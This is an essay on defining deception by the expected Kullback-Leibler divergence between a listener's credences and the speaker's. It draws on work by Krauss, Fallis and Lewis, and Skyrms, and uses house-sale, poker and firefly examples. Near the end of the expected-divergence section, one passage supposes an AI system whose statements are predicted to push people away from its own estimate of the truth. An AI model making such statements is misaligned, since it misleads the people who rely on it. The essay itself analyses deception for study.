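# Defining deception by comparing a listener's beliefs with the speaker's credences

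## Credences, assertions and the usual definition of deception

Most philosophers who define deception start from the idea that one person deceives another by getting him to believe something false. This definition fits plain cases, but it fits less well when the listener becomes only somewhat surer of a falsehood. A probabilistic account replaces beliefs with *credences*, degrees of belief that run from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A statement then counts as deceptive when the speaker expects it to move the listener's credences further from her own. Rival accounts define deception in terms of the truth, the speaker's sincerity or intention, or the listener's later decisions.

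Suppose Alice is selling a house to Bob. She is 0.9 confident that the roof leaks, because a roofer inspected it in March and told her it very probably does. Bob has looked at the ceilings, found no evidence either way, and is 0.5 confident that it leaks.

If Alice knows that the roof leaks and tells Bob that it is sound, she is lying. She can also mislead him without lying by remarking, truthfully and in a reassuring tone, that a roofer inspected it in March, and letting him assume that the roofer was satisfied. In a third case, no roofer came, and Alice tells Bob that the roof is sound because she is 0.9 confident that it is. If it leaks, she has made an honest mistake, although Bob is as badly informed as if she had lied.

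### What the traditional definitions require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definitions of both. A person lies when she makes a statement to someone, believing it to be false and intending him to believe it. A person deceives when she intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief that she knows or believes to be false.

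Alice can lie to Bob even if he doesn't believe her, but she deceives him only if he ends up with a false belief. Otherwise, she has merely tried to. Deception doesn't require a statement, since Alice could paint over a damp patch, and it doesn't require a falsehood either. On the traditional definition, her remark about the roofer deceives Bob as soon as he concludes from it that the roof is sound.

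Does a lie have to be false? The encyclopedia's test case comes from a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner of the Fascists in the Spanish Civil War, tells his interrogators that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks Gris is somewhere else, but by chance Gris is in the cemetery. On the traditional definition Ibbieta lied, and yet he did not deceive anyone about where Gris was. Fallis, in *What is Lying*, reports that almost all philosophers agree that a lie need not be false, and he quotes Augustine for the view that the speaker's own mind settles the matter. Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, finds near unanimity on two necessary conditions: the liar says that p, and she believes that not-p. (Krauss himself rejects the second condition, as does Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, because it leaves out speakers who are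 only partly confident.)

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, use a more demanding notion, the full-fledged lie, which combines an intent to deceive, literally false words, and a false impression in the listener. Without the intent, it is an honest misstatement. They call an act or statement a *palter* if it is meant to mislead and does so without false words. One of them makes furniture, and he palters if he answers "thank you" when a friend admires the shop-bought desk in his office. The other plays tournament bridge, and he palters if he mentions reaching the finals of a world championship without adding that 10 percent of the pairs did so. Alice's remark about the roofer is also a palter. Schauer and Zeckhauser conjecture that palters do more harm in total than lies, since they are harder to detect and people seldom punish them. They have no tally to support this, but their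 reasoning gives some reason not to make false sentences a requirement for deception.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can deceive by mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying, some, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, accept that this is possible. Many others hold that deceiving must be intentional, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

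### Shifting confidence without producing a belief

All of this treats belief as something Bob either has or lacks. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, give two cases in which that is too coarse. A weather report may raise someone's credence in rain without making her believe that it will rain. A large poker bet may create enough doubt to make an opponent fold without convincing him that the bettor has a strong hand. Fallis points out elsewhere that the bet is not a lie, because the player has stated nothing. But a player who bluffs successfully this way has surely deceived his opponent, even though the opponent need not believe anything false.

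One could try to keep the traditional definition by saying how much confidence amounts to a belief. The best-known proposal is the Lockean thesis, that a person should believe whatever she gives a credence above some threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) shows where such a threshold could come from. Suppose believing a truth has value R, believing a falsehood has value −W, and suspending judgment has value 0. Believing with credence p then has expected value pR − (1−p)W, which is positive exactly when p is above W/(R+W). The threshold is 0.6 when R = 2 and W = 3, and about 0.67 when R = 1 and W = 2, so someone with credence 0.65 should believe in the first case and suspend judgment in the second.

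This is a problem for any definition of deception that depends on outright belief. Suppose Alice's words bring Bob's credence that the roof is sound to 0.65, when in fact it leaks. Under such a definition, whether she deceived him would depend on how much he minds being wrong, which has nothing to do with how she changed his view of the roof. Using a fixed threshold for belief also leads to odd results. If the threshold is 0.9, raising Bob's credence in a falsehood from 0.89 to 0.91 produces a false belief, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.85 does not.

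A defender of the traditional definition could answer that Bob does acquire a false outright belief, namely that Alice thinks the roof is sound. This answer works fairly well for the lie but is much less convincing for the poker bet, because an opponent who knows that people bluff may have no settled belief about what the bettor thinks of his own cards.

Several philosophers had already loosened the requirement. Fallis and Lewis say that Chisholm and Feehan, Julia Staffel, and Fallis himself in earlier work all allow that one can deceive someone just by shifting his credences. According to Krauss, Chisholm and Feehan mention that the extent of a deception depends on how strongly the victim comes to believe the falsehood. Fallis observes that a liar who expects suspicion may still hope to make her listener more confident of something false.

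Staffel and Fallis developed the point in reply to Roy Sorensen, who had described what he called *knowledge-lies*. Someone who tells a knowledge-lie wants to stop the listener from knowing that a claim is untrue, but does not aim to make him believe it. Suppose Bob will walk away from the sale only if he *knows* that the roof leaks. Alice's denial then only has to leave him in some doubt. Sorensen concluded that such lies are not meant to deceive. Staffel and Fallis answered that in the interesting cases they do involve deception, because the listener becomes more confident of a falsehood, and Fallis, in *What liars can tell us about the knowledge norm of practical reasoning*, gave a Bayesian analysis of Sorensen's examples. *Knowledge‐lies re‐examined* (2017) suggests that Sorensen could avoid this objection by defining a knowledge-lie as an assertion meant to make the listener stop trusting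 *all* testimony on the question. Such an assertion is not intended as evidence for what it states. But this definition changes which assertions count as knowledge-lies, and it does not address the ordinary case, in which Alice's denial raises doubt because Bob gives it some weight.

### How Bob updates

To say how much weight Bob gives to what Alice tells him, we need a model of how he learns from it. The standard rule for changing credences on new evidence is *conditionalization*. When a person learns E for certain, her new credence in X should be her old credence in X-and-E divided by her old credence in E. The old credence is called her *prior*, and the new one her *posterior*.

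What Bob learns for certain is that Alice *said* the roof is sound. He does not learn that it is. Let q be his prior that the roof is sound, and suppose he thinks that Alice's reports on such things are right with probability r, whichever way the truth lies. He then reasons about the two ways in which he could have come to hear those words:

- The roof is sound and Alice reports correctly. He gives this probability qr.
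- The roof leaks and Alice reports wrongly. He gives this probability (1−q)(1−r).

His posterior is the share that the first possibility takes of the total:

qr / (qr + (1−q)(1−r))

With q = 0.5 and r = 0.9, this is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Alice's statement raises Bob's credence that the roof is sound from 0.5 to 0.9, so his credence that it leaks falls to 0.1. If she had told him that it leaks, then by the same calculation his credence in a leak would have risen to 0.9, the same as hers.

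The formula is easier to read in terms of odds. Hearing the report multiplies Bob's odds that it is true by r/(1−r), which is 9 when r = 0.9. If Bob starts with credence 0.95 that the roof *leaks*, his odds that it is sound are 1 to 19. Alice's denial changes these to 9 to 19, and his credence in a leak falls to about 0.68. He still thinks a leak is more likely, but he can no longer claim to know there is one, which is all that someone telling a knowledge-lie wants to achieve.

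If r is 0.5, the odds do not change and Bob learns nothing from what Alice says. If r is below 0.5, the odds move the other way, so Alice can mislead Bob by telling the truth. The encyclopedia entry on lying illustrates this with an old joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. If Trofim expects Pavel to lie, he will conclude that Pavel is going to Minsk.

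The formula assumes a plain yes-or-no report and a listener who thinks Alice equally reliable in both directions, so it does not directly cover the remark about the roofer, but conditionalization still applies. Bob must estimate how much more likely a seller would be to volunteer that remark if her roof were sound than if it leaked. If he thinks it is three times as likely, his even odds become 3 to 1, and his credence that the roof is sound rises to 0.75. The palter shifts his credence less than the lie did, but in the same direction and by the same mechanism.

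### Measuring the gap between two people

Unlike a belief, which is either true or false, a credence can be more or less accurate. A *scoring rule* assigns a score to a credence based on whether the proposition is true. The scores here measure *inaccuracy*, so lower is better. Krauss notes that philosophers disagree about many aspects of these rules but widely agree that accuracy should improve as a credence approaches the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false).

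Two rules matter most here. The *logarithmic rule* scores a person by her *surprisal*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what is true. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The *Brier rule* uses the squared distance between the credence and the truth, which is (1−x)² for credence x in a true proposition and x² for credence x in a false one. For several propositions, the rule adds up the squares. If the roof leaks, the scores are as follows.

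| Credence that the roof leaks | Surprisal (nats) | Brier inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 |

Both rules penalize Bob far more if he trusted Alice's lie than if he had no idea what was true. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and is infinite when he is certain of a falsehood, compared with 1 under the Brier rule.

Alice does not know for certain whether the roof leaks, so when she thinks about how inaccurate Bob is, she can only work out an expected score, weighting each possibility by her own credence. This is where *strict propriety* comes in. A scoring rule is strictly proper if each person, whatever her credences, expects them to be less inaccurate than any others. The Brier rule has this property, as a line of algebra shows. Someone with credence p expects a person with credence x to score

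p(1−x)² + (1−p)x² = (x−p)² + p(1−p)

The second term does not depend on x, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when x = p. So Alice, whose credence is 0.9, expects an inaccuracy of 0.09 for herself and 0.25 for Bob, whose credence is 0.5. The difference of 0.16 is the square of the gap between their credences.

Some rules that seem plausible don't behave like this. If inaccuracy were measured by the distance from the truth, without squaring it, Alice would expect a score of 0.18 for her own credence of 0.9 and only 0.10 for complete certainty that the roof leaks. By her own lights, she ought to become certain without any new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic utility reports James Joyce's general argument against such rules. Joyce argues that any coherent set of credences is the one rational response to some body of evidence, which it could not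 be if a person holding those credences would expect a different set to be more accurate. Alan Hájek has criticised the argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

The logarithmic rule is strictly proper too, and the expected difference that it yields has a name of its own. Alice expects a surprisal of about 0.33 nats for herself, because she is fairly sure but not certain. She expects 0.69 for Bob, who will be equally surprised either way. The difference is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of Bob's credences from Alice's. If p is her distribution over the possible answers and q is his, then

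KL(p||q) = the sum, over the answers, of p ln(p/q)

The question about the roof has two possible answers, so the sum has two terms, 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters. Weighting by Bob's even credences instead gives about 0.51 nats.

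The figure of 0.37 nats describes Bob before Alice speaks. After she tells him that the roof is sound and he trusts her, his credence in a leak is 0.1. One could compare this credence with the truth about the roof, as Fallis and Lewis do when they count a person as misled if his credences end up further from the truth. One could also compare it with Alice's own credences. Krauss points out that a speaker who expects her own credences to be the most accurate must also think that anyone who moves away from them has become less accurate. A third option is to set both comparisons aside and look at what Bob now offers for the house.

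In the ordinary lie these comparisons tend to agree, but they can disagree when the speaker is mistaken. Suppose the roofer was wrong and the roof is sound. Alice's lie then moves Bob's beliefs closer to the truth and further from what she thinks. In the honest mistake, Alice is 0.9 confident that a leaking roof is sound and tells Bob so. He ends up with exactly her credences, but his surprisal on learning that the roof leaks rises from 0.69 nats to 2.30.

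## Deception as pushing a listener away from the speaker's credences

An honest mistake by Alice brings Bob's credences into line with her own, while a lie pushes them away. Under the *expected-divergence criterion*, a statement is deceptive if the speaker expects it to leave the listener's credences further from hers than they were before. Whether Alice's statement is deceptive therefore depends on what she thinks about the roof, what she thinks Bob believes, and how she thinks he will take her words, not on whether the roof actually leaks or her words are literally true.

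Let p be Alice's distribution over the possible answers, q Bob's distribution before she speaks, and q_s his distribution once he has taken in her statement s. If Alice knows exactly how Bob will react, her statement is deceptive when

KL(p||q_s) > KL(p||q)

Because p comes first, Alice's credences supply the weights, so Bob's errors count most on the answers she considers likely. Usually she won't know exactly what Bob believes or how he will react, in which case she averages each side over her probabilities for both. The statement is deceptive if the left side has the larger average.

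### A true remark about a surveyor

Suppose a surveyor came to the house in June to check the foundations. He found nothing wrong, but he never saw the roof. Alice knows this, so she is still 0.9 confident that the roof leaks. She tells Bob, truly, that a surveyor came and found nothing wrong.

Bob starts at 0.5. Alice expects him to think that a seller is four times as likely to say this if her roof is sound as if it leaks. His even odds then become 1 to 4, and his credence in a leak falls to 0.2. The divergence of his credences from hers was 0.37 nats before she spoke. Afterwards it is

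0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208, or about 1.15 nats

So the remark is deceptive by a margin of 0.78 nats, even though it is true. If Alice had added that the surveyor did not go up to the roof, Bob would have had no reason to change his credence from 0.5, and the margin would have been zero.

Now suppose Alice thinks there is only a 3 in 4 chance that Bob's credence will drop to 0.2. Otherwise he will notice that she avoided mentioning the roof, take this as a bad sign and rise to 0.8, where the divergence is only 0.04. The average divergence after her remark is 0.75 × 1.15 + 0.25 × 0.04, or about 0.87 nats. This is well above the 0.37 before it, so the remark is still deceptive. It would stop being deceptive only if she thought the chance of fooling him was below about 30 percent.

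### From divergence to surprise

Few people think about their listeners in terms of KL divergence, but the condition has an equivalent that is easier to grasp. Since ln(p/q) is ln p minus ln q, the divergence is the surprisal that Alice expects of Bob minus the surprisal that she expects of herself:

KL(p||q) = sum of p × (−ln q) − sum of p × (−ln p)

After she speaks, q_s replaces q. The sum for Alice's own surprisal stays the same, because she learns nothing about the roof from her own remark. It therefore drops out when we subtract the divergence before from the divergence after:

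KL(p||q_s) − KL(p||q) = sum of p × (−ln q_s) − sum of p × (−ln q)

The divergence rises by the same amount as Bob's expected surprisal. So Alice's statement is deceptive if she expects it to make Bob more surprised to learn the truth as she understands it.

In the surveyor case, Alice expects Bob's surprisal to be 0.69 nats before she speaks. Afterwards she expects it to be 0.9 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 1.47 nats, so the rise is again 0.78. This rise is an average of two possible changes, weighted by her credences of 0.9 that the roof leaks and 0.1 that it is sound. If the roof leaks, her remark has raised Bob's surprisal by 0.92. If the roof is sound, her remark has lowered his surprisal by 0.47 and accidentally made his belief more accurate.

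One can also express the rise as a factor. The remark multiplies Bob's probability for a leak by 0.4 and his probability for a sound roof by 1.6. The geometric average of these factors, weighted by Alice's credences, is about 0.46. So, roughly, Alice expects her remark to cut Bob's probability for the truth by a little more than half.

When Alice is uncertain about what Bob thinks, the step from divergence to surprise assumes that she treats his state of mind and the state of the roof as independent, so that learning what he thinks would tell her nothing about the roof. This is approximately true for a buyer who has only looked at the ceilings. It fails when the listener knows much more than the speaker, as when a patient describes her symptoms to a cardiologist. In such cases, the definition in terms of surprise is better.

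### Krauss's condition on lying

Krauss arrived at much the same idea in 2017 by asking why liars are blameworthy. He argued that they put their listeners at risk of harm. People rely on their credences to get what they want, and the less accurate those credences are, the less likely people are to get it. A liar who expects her listener to trust her expects to make his credences less accurate, so she puts him at risk even if no harm follows.

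Krauss uses *epistemic damage* to mean the increase in inaccuracy that a listener suffers by trusting a liar, and *expected epistemic damage* to mean the increase that the liar expects him to suffer. A liar who has her facts wrong can expect to do damage but leave her listener better informed. For Krauss, the blame depends on the damage she expected.

The damage Alice expects to cause also depends on how confident she is. She says "the roof is sound" in the same way whatever her private confidence, so Bob's credence should move by the same amount each time. Suppose her words lower his credence in a leak from 0.5 to 0.2. Measured by surprisal, she expects damage of 0.92 nats if she is certain that the roof leaks, 0.78 if her credence in a leak is 0.9, and 0.36 if it is 0.6. Krauss concludes that blame for lying comes in degrees in the same way.

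This is Krauss's main reason for rejecting the usual condition that a liar must believe her assertion to be false. A speaker with credence 0.6 that it will rain may not count as believing that it will. If she says that it won't rain, she still expects anyone who trusts her to be worse off, as a fully convinced liar would, only by less. Krauss compares the belief condition to a definition of theft as taking property worth at least $100, which would need some justification for not counting the taking of $40 as theft. There might be a practical reason for that cut-off, such as a rule about which cases the police must investigate, but he sees no such reason for one in the definition of lying.

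Marsili had proposed a weaker condition, that the speaker must be more confident that her assertion is false than that it is true. Krauss answers with a case in which the speaker is slightly more confident that it is true. Her credence in the proposition is 0.51, and she knows that her listener's is 0.5. She asserts the proposition without hedging, and he assumes that she is much surer than she is and raises his credence to 0.8.

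His credences were very close to hers to begin with. Their KL divergence from hers was 0.0002 nats, and now it is about 0.21. With a credence of 0.51, she could move him only to about 0.52 before she would expect to leave him worse off than he started. To move him to 0.8 without expecting to harm him, she would need a credence of at least about 0.66. She has not lied on either the usual view or Marsili's, but Krauss thinks she is to blame for exactly the reason that liars are.

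Many people would call this overclaiming but hesitate to call it a lie. It is much easier to accept that the speaker was *deceptive*, because she knew he would think she was far surer than she was, and she could have avoided this by saying it was close to a coin toss.

Krauss proposes replacing the belief condition with the *worse-off requirement*. A speaker lies only if she expects the listener to suffer positive epistemic damage with respect to the proposition she asserts, supposing he trusts her about it at all. This necessary condition differs from the expected-divergence criterion in two ways.

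One difference is that only the worse-off requirement supposes that the listener trusts the speaker. Some philosophers recognise *bald-faced lies*, in which the speaker believes that what she says is false and that nobody will trust her. If Alice expects Bob to ignore her, she expects no change in his credences, so she isn't deceiving him on the expected-divergence criterion. She can still satisfy the worse-off requirement, because it concerns what would happen if he did trust her. Krauss includes this supposition deliberately, to leave open whether a liar must intend to deceive.

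The other difference is that Krauss looks only at the proposition asserted. In the surveyor case, Alice asserts that a surveyor came and found nothing. This makes Bob more accurate on that question but damages his view of the roof, which she never mentioned. By Krauss's test her remark isn't a lie, which seems right. He adds that expected damage can explain, in a closely related way, why we blame speakers for some assertions that aren't lies. The expected-divergence criterion applies this explanation to any question on which the speaker's words may change the listener's beliefs, and treats the result as a definition of deception.

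A referee for Krauss's article suggested an awkward case. A speaker has credence 0.6 in a proposition and knows that her listener's credence is 0.9. His evidence makes her confident that his credence won't fall much below 0.6 whatever she says. She tells him, as a kindness, that the proposition is false. If his credence falls to 0.6, the divergence falls from 0.31 nats to zero. She has said the opposite of what she thinks more likely, and she expects to improve his view by doing so.

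Krauss replies that most people wouldn't call this a lie, since the speaker is trying to make the listener more accurate. If some people's intuitions differ, he accepts the conflict because his condition handles many other cases better. His reply is reasonable for the disputed proposition, but the speaker has also given her listener a false idea of her own opinion. The online essay *on lies and liars* has a broader definition that would count this as lying. It defines lying as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world *or about what the speaker believes*. The definition includes omission and misdirection, and the essay allows that there can be good reasons for lying.

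### Why the two accounts agree

Krauss speaks of inaccuracy, never mentions KL divergence, and avoids choosing a scoring rule. To connect the listener's inaccuracy with his distance from the speaker's credences, he relies on *immodesty*, the principle that a rational person expects her own credences to be more accurate than any others. If she expected other credences to be more accurate, it would be irrational not to switch to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic utility presents such reasoning as decision theory with states of mind in place of actions. Krauss describes immodesty as the general consensus but notes some controversy about it.

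He infers that, from the speaker's point of view, anyone whose credence moves further from hers has become less accurate. This inference needs slightly more than her own immodesty, because Alice could expect her own credence to be the most accurate without expecting every step away from it to reduce accuracy. The inference holds if the scoring rule is strictly proper, so that people with *any* credences are immodest.

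Suppose Bob's credence in a single proposition moves from x to y, directly away from Alice's credence p, so that p < x < y. The inaccuracy a person expects this move to add is an average of the change if the proposition is true and the change if it is false, weighted by her own credence, so it changes linearly with that credence. Someone with credence x expects the move to make Bob less accurate, because it takes him away from her credence. Someone with credence y expects it to make him more accurate. The expected increase in inaccuracy therefore falls as a person's credence rises. Alice's credence is lower than x, so she expects a larger increase than the person with credence x does.

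This covers a listener who moves away from Alice's credence while staying on one side of it. A general identity covers the rest, including a listener who jumps from one side to the other. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains it with a forecasting tournament, in which a forecaster states a distribution and then receives a penalty that depends on what happens. In 1950 Brier was the first to look for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and in 1956 McCarthy first clearly stated the modern idea of propriety. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty only by stating what she believes.

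In deception, the credences that Alice scores are Bob's. She can work out what penalty she would expect for a forecaster who announced them. This expected inaccuracy has two parts:

expected inaccuracy of q, by Alice's lights = H(p) + D(p, q)

Here H(p), which Waghmare and Ziegel call the entropy, is the inaccuracy Alice expects of her own credences. D(p, q), the divergence of Bob's credences from hers, is the extra inaccuracy she expects of his.

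So far, D is defined only as what remains after subtracting H. Strict propriety guarantees that D is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Under the unsquared distance from the truth, which is not a proper rule, someone certain of a leak would have a "divergence" of −0.08 from Alice, whose credence is 0.9.

H(p) depends only on Alice, so it is the same before and after a statement and cancels when we compare Bob's expected inaccuracy at the two times. The expected epistemic damage is therefore exactly the expected rise in D. Alice expects to make Bob less accurate if and only if she expects to push him away from her credences, provided that both conditions use the same question, the same strictly proper rule and the same assumptions about how Bob will react.

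For the logarithmic rule, H is Shannon's entropy and D is KL divergence, so the derivation is the same as the one in terms of surprisal. For the Brier rule on a single proposition, H is p(1−p) and D is the squared gap, (p−q)². In the surveyor case, H stays at 0.09. The squared gap between Alice's and Bob's credences grows from 0.16 to 0.49, so the inaccuracy Alice expects of Bob's credence rises from 0.25 to 0.58.

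The identity doesn't hold for every measure of the gap between two distributions. Waghmare and Ziegel note that of the φ-divergences, a popular family that includes the total variation and Hellinger distances, only KL divergence corresponds to a proper scoring rule. Someone who prefers total variation can still say that Alice pushed Bob's credences away from hers, but cannot equate this with expected damage to his accuracy under a proper scoring rule. Different strictly proper rules can also give different results for the same statement. Even so, strictly proper rules are now the measures that philosophers most commonly assume in this area, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*.

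### Lies, misleading truths and honest mistakes

The table applies the criterion to the surveyor's visit and four other versions of the house sale. In the last row, Alice believes the roof is sound.

| What Alice says | Her credence in a leak | Bob's credence in a leak | KL before | KL after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The roof is sound" (a lie that Bob trusts) | 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.76 | +1.39 |
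| A surveyor found nothing | 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.37 | 1.15 | +0.78 |
| A roofer inspected it in March | 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.95 | +0.58 |
| "The roof is sound" (to a Bob who is nearly sure that it leaks) | 0.9 | 0.95 → 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.14 | +0.12 |
| "The roof is sound" (an honest mistake) | 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.37 |

The criterion treats the two remarks about inspections the same way as the lies, and the results differ only in size. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, describes a long debate over whether lying is a distinctive wrong or morally on a par with "merely misleading" someone, as these remarks do. The expected-divergence criterion can't settle that debate, because it defines deception without measuring how bad it is. It does show that lying and misleading both push the listener away from the speaker's credences. Nesov and Grognor, in *Not Technically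 A Lie*, take the purpose of communication to be the transfer of beliefs, and conclude that there is little practical distinction between lying and saying something literally true that leads the listener to a false conclusion. If Alice had found a true remark that moved Bob's credence to 0.1, its row in the table would have the same numbers as the lie's.

The honest mistake has a negative deception score however badly things turn out. Alice expects Bob to end up with credences like hers, which she thinks are the best ones for him to have. If the roof leaks, Bob has every reason to be upset about the information Alice gave him, but she wasn't being deceptive.

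A lie that happens to be true still counts as deceptive. When Sartre's Ibbieta sends his interrogators to the cemetery, he expects to move them away from his own view of where Gris is, so his statement is deceptive even though it leads them to him. The criterion classifies statements by what the speaker could foresee when making them. Whether the deception worked is a separate question, so the criterion doesn't really conflict with the traditional definition, which counts only successful deception.

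This definition also removes the trouble with thresholds. If Alice's credence that the roof leaks is 0.9, raising Bob's credence that it is sound from 0.89 to 0.91 adds 0.18 nats to his expected surprisal, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.85 adds 1.38 nats. Both changes are deceptive, but the second is more deceptive because it pushes Bob further from Alice's credences.

The same arithmetic applies to the poker bluff. Suppose a player who knows her hand is weak makes a large bet and expects it to raise her opponent's credence that the hand is strong from 0.3 to 0.5. His surprisal on seeing her cards would rise from 0.36 to 0.69, so the bet is deceptive.

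Finally, the criterion can apply to speakers whose intentions are unclear. Alice may mention the surveyor mainly to fill a silence, while knowing what Bob will conclude from it. Even she may be unable to say whether she meant to mislead him. Her expecting the effect is enough to meet the criterion, because the formula doesn't refer to her purpose in speaking.

A speaker does need one set of probabilities about the world and another about what the listener believes and how he will update. An organisation might have both, and so might an AI system that chooses its statements by predicting how people will respond. Even if such a system was built to get people to do something and has no goal concerning their beliefs, its statement is deceptive if the system has an estimate of the truth and predicts that the statement will move people further from that estimate. Nobody has to decide whether the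 system "wanted" to deceive. But the definition can't be applied to a system that predicts only what people will do after a statement and has no estimate of what they believe, because there is no q or q_s to put into the formula.

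## Deception as pushing a listener away from the truth

A firefly has no estimate of the truth and no model of what other fireflies believe, so the expected-divergence criterion can't apply to it. Biologists nevertheless describe some fireflies as deceptive. When a female of the genus *Photuris* sees a male of the genus *Photinus*, she may copy the flashes that females of his species use, lure him in and eat him. To cover such cases, several philosophers and biologists hold that a deceptive signal moves the receiver's probabilities away from the actual state of the world, and that it doesn't do so by chance.

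### Skyrms's definition

This view relies on the sender-receiver game, a model the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. The sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. The receiver, who can't see the state, then chooses an act. The state and the act together determine what each player gets. Signals have no meaning of their own, so what the receiver can learn from one depends on how often senders use it in each state. Lewis studied games in which both players want the same outcome. Brian Skyrms, in his book *Signals* (2010), also considered games in which the players' interests conflict and the sender may gain by misinforming the receiver.

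Skyrms, as Fallis and Lewis quote him, counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He counts misinformation as deception if senders use it systematically and benefit from it at the receiver's expense.

The probabilities can reflect how senders have used the signal in the past rather than anyone's credences, which lets Skyrms apply the definition even to bacteria. Any definition of deception has to exclude signals that mislead by accident. The traditional definition does this by requiring that the deceiver intend to mislead, whereas this one requires that the sender benefit. Natural selection can rule out accident without intention. A female firefly who catches more prey leaves more offspring, so the false flashes persist *because* they mislead. Fallis and Lewis also count benefits to the sender's genes, since an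 animal may help its relatives survive by misleading others at some cost to itself.

### The shell game

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that the sender benefits from sending, but they object to how he defines "misleading" and "benefits".

Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. A player turns over the third cup and finds nothing, so her probabilities change from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the second cup, she now gives a higher probability to a false state, that it is under the first. The empty cup is therefore misleading by Skyrms's test, although she has only learned one place where the ball isn't. The same thing happens whenever someone rules out one of three or more possibilities, because its probability shifts to the others.

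The test also gives strange results for sequences of evidence, where, as Fallis and Lewis put it, "two epistemic wrongs can make an epistemic right". Suppose the ball is under the first cup, and some evidence shifts the player's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This is misleading by Skyrms's test, because the second cup's probability has risen. Evidence that shifts them back is misleading too, and so is evidence that shifts them from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), because in both cases the third cup's probability rises. But the first and last shifts together take her from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which raises the probability of the true state and lowers that of both false ones.

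They fix this by assessing the whole distribution, so a signal is misleading if it leaves the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They don't choose a measure of inaccuracy, because the measures epistemologists have proposed agree on all the paper's examples. The table gives the results for surprisal and the Brier rule. Its last row comes from a mating game described below.

| Shift in probabilities | True state | Surprisal (nats) | Brier inaccuracy |
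|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) → (1/2, 1/2, 0) | second | 1.10 → 0.69 | 0.67 → 0.50 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) → (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | first | 1.10 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.56 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) → (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | first | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.56 → 0.38 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) → (7/9, 2/9, 0) | second | 1.10 → 1.50 | 0.67 → 1.21 |

The first three shifts all make the receiver more accurate. In the loop, only the move back to even probabilities is misleading.

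This repair brings the truth-based view close to the expected-divergence criterion. If p gives probability 1 to the true state, KL(p||q) is the surprisal of the true state under q. So, under the logarithmic rule, a signal moves the receiver away from the truth exactly when it moves him away from the credences of a sender who knows the truth. The senders in these games observe the true state. The two reference points can give different results only when the sender might be wrong.

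### A signal that does mislead

Fallis and Lewis illustrate their view with an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, in equal numbers. A female signals to a male, who then chooses where to mate. Each cell of the table gives her payoff, then his.

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
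| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In what Fallis and Lewis call Signaling System 1.1, terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. A male who receives the shared signal assigns probability 1/2 to terrestrial, 1/2 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic, and goes to the beach. If the female is amphibious, Skyrms's definition makes her a deceiver, since her signal has raised his probability that she is terrestrial. She also gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, while he gets 8 instead of 10. But his probabilities have shifted exactly as the player's did in the shell game, and he has correctly ruled out an aquatic female. Fallis and Lewis conclude that she hasn't misled him.

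In Signaling System 1.2, terrestrial females send signal 1 seven times out of nine and signal 2 otherwise. Amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females always send signal 3. When an amphibious female sends signal 1, the male assigns probability 7/9 to her being terrestrial and 0 to her being aquatic. His probability for her true type, amphibious, falls from 1/3 to 2/9.

He has also correctly ruled out an aquatic female, so it isn't obvious that he is less accurate overall. To show that he is, Fallis and Lewis compare his new distribution with (2/3, 1/3, 0), which gives the truth the same probability as the even distribution does but puts the rest on a single falsehood. This distribution is no more accurate than the even one on any of the proposed measures. The male's new distribution moves more probability from the truth to the same falsehood, which makes it worse still, so the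 signal is misleading.

The male responds in the best way to how females use the signals. A receiver like this becomes more accurate on average, even though particular signals mislead him. After signal 1, the beach is worth 8 to him and dry land about 7.8. The female gets her maximum of 10 whatever her type. Neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so the system is an equilibrium, which explains why the misleading signal persists.

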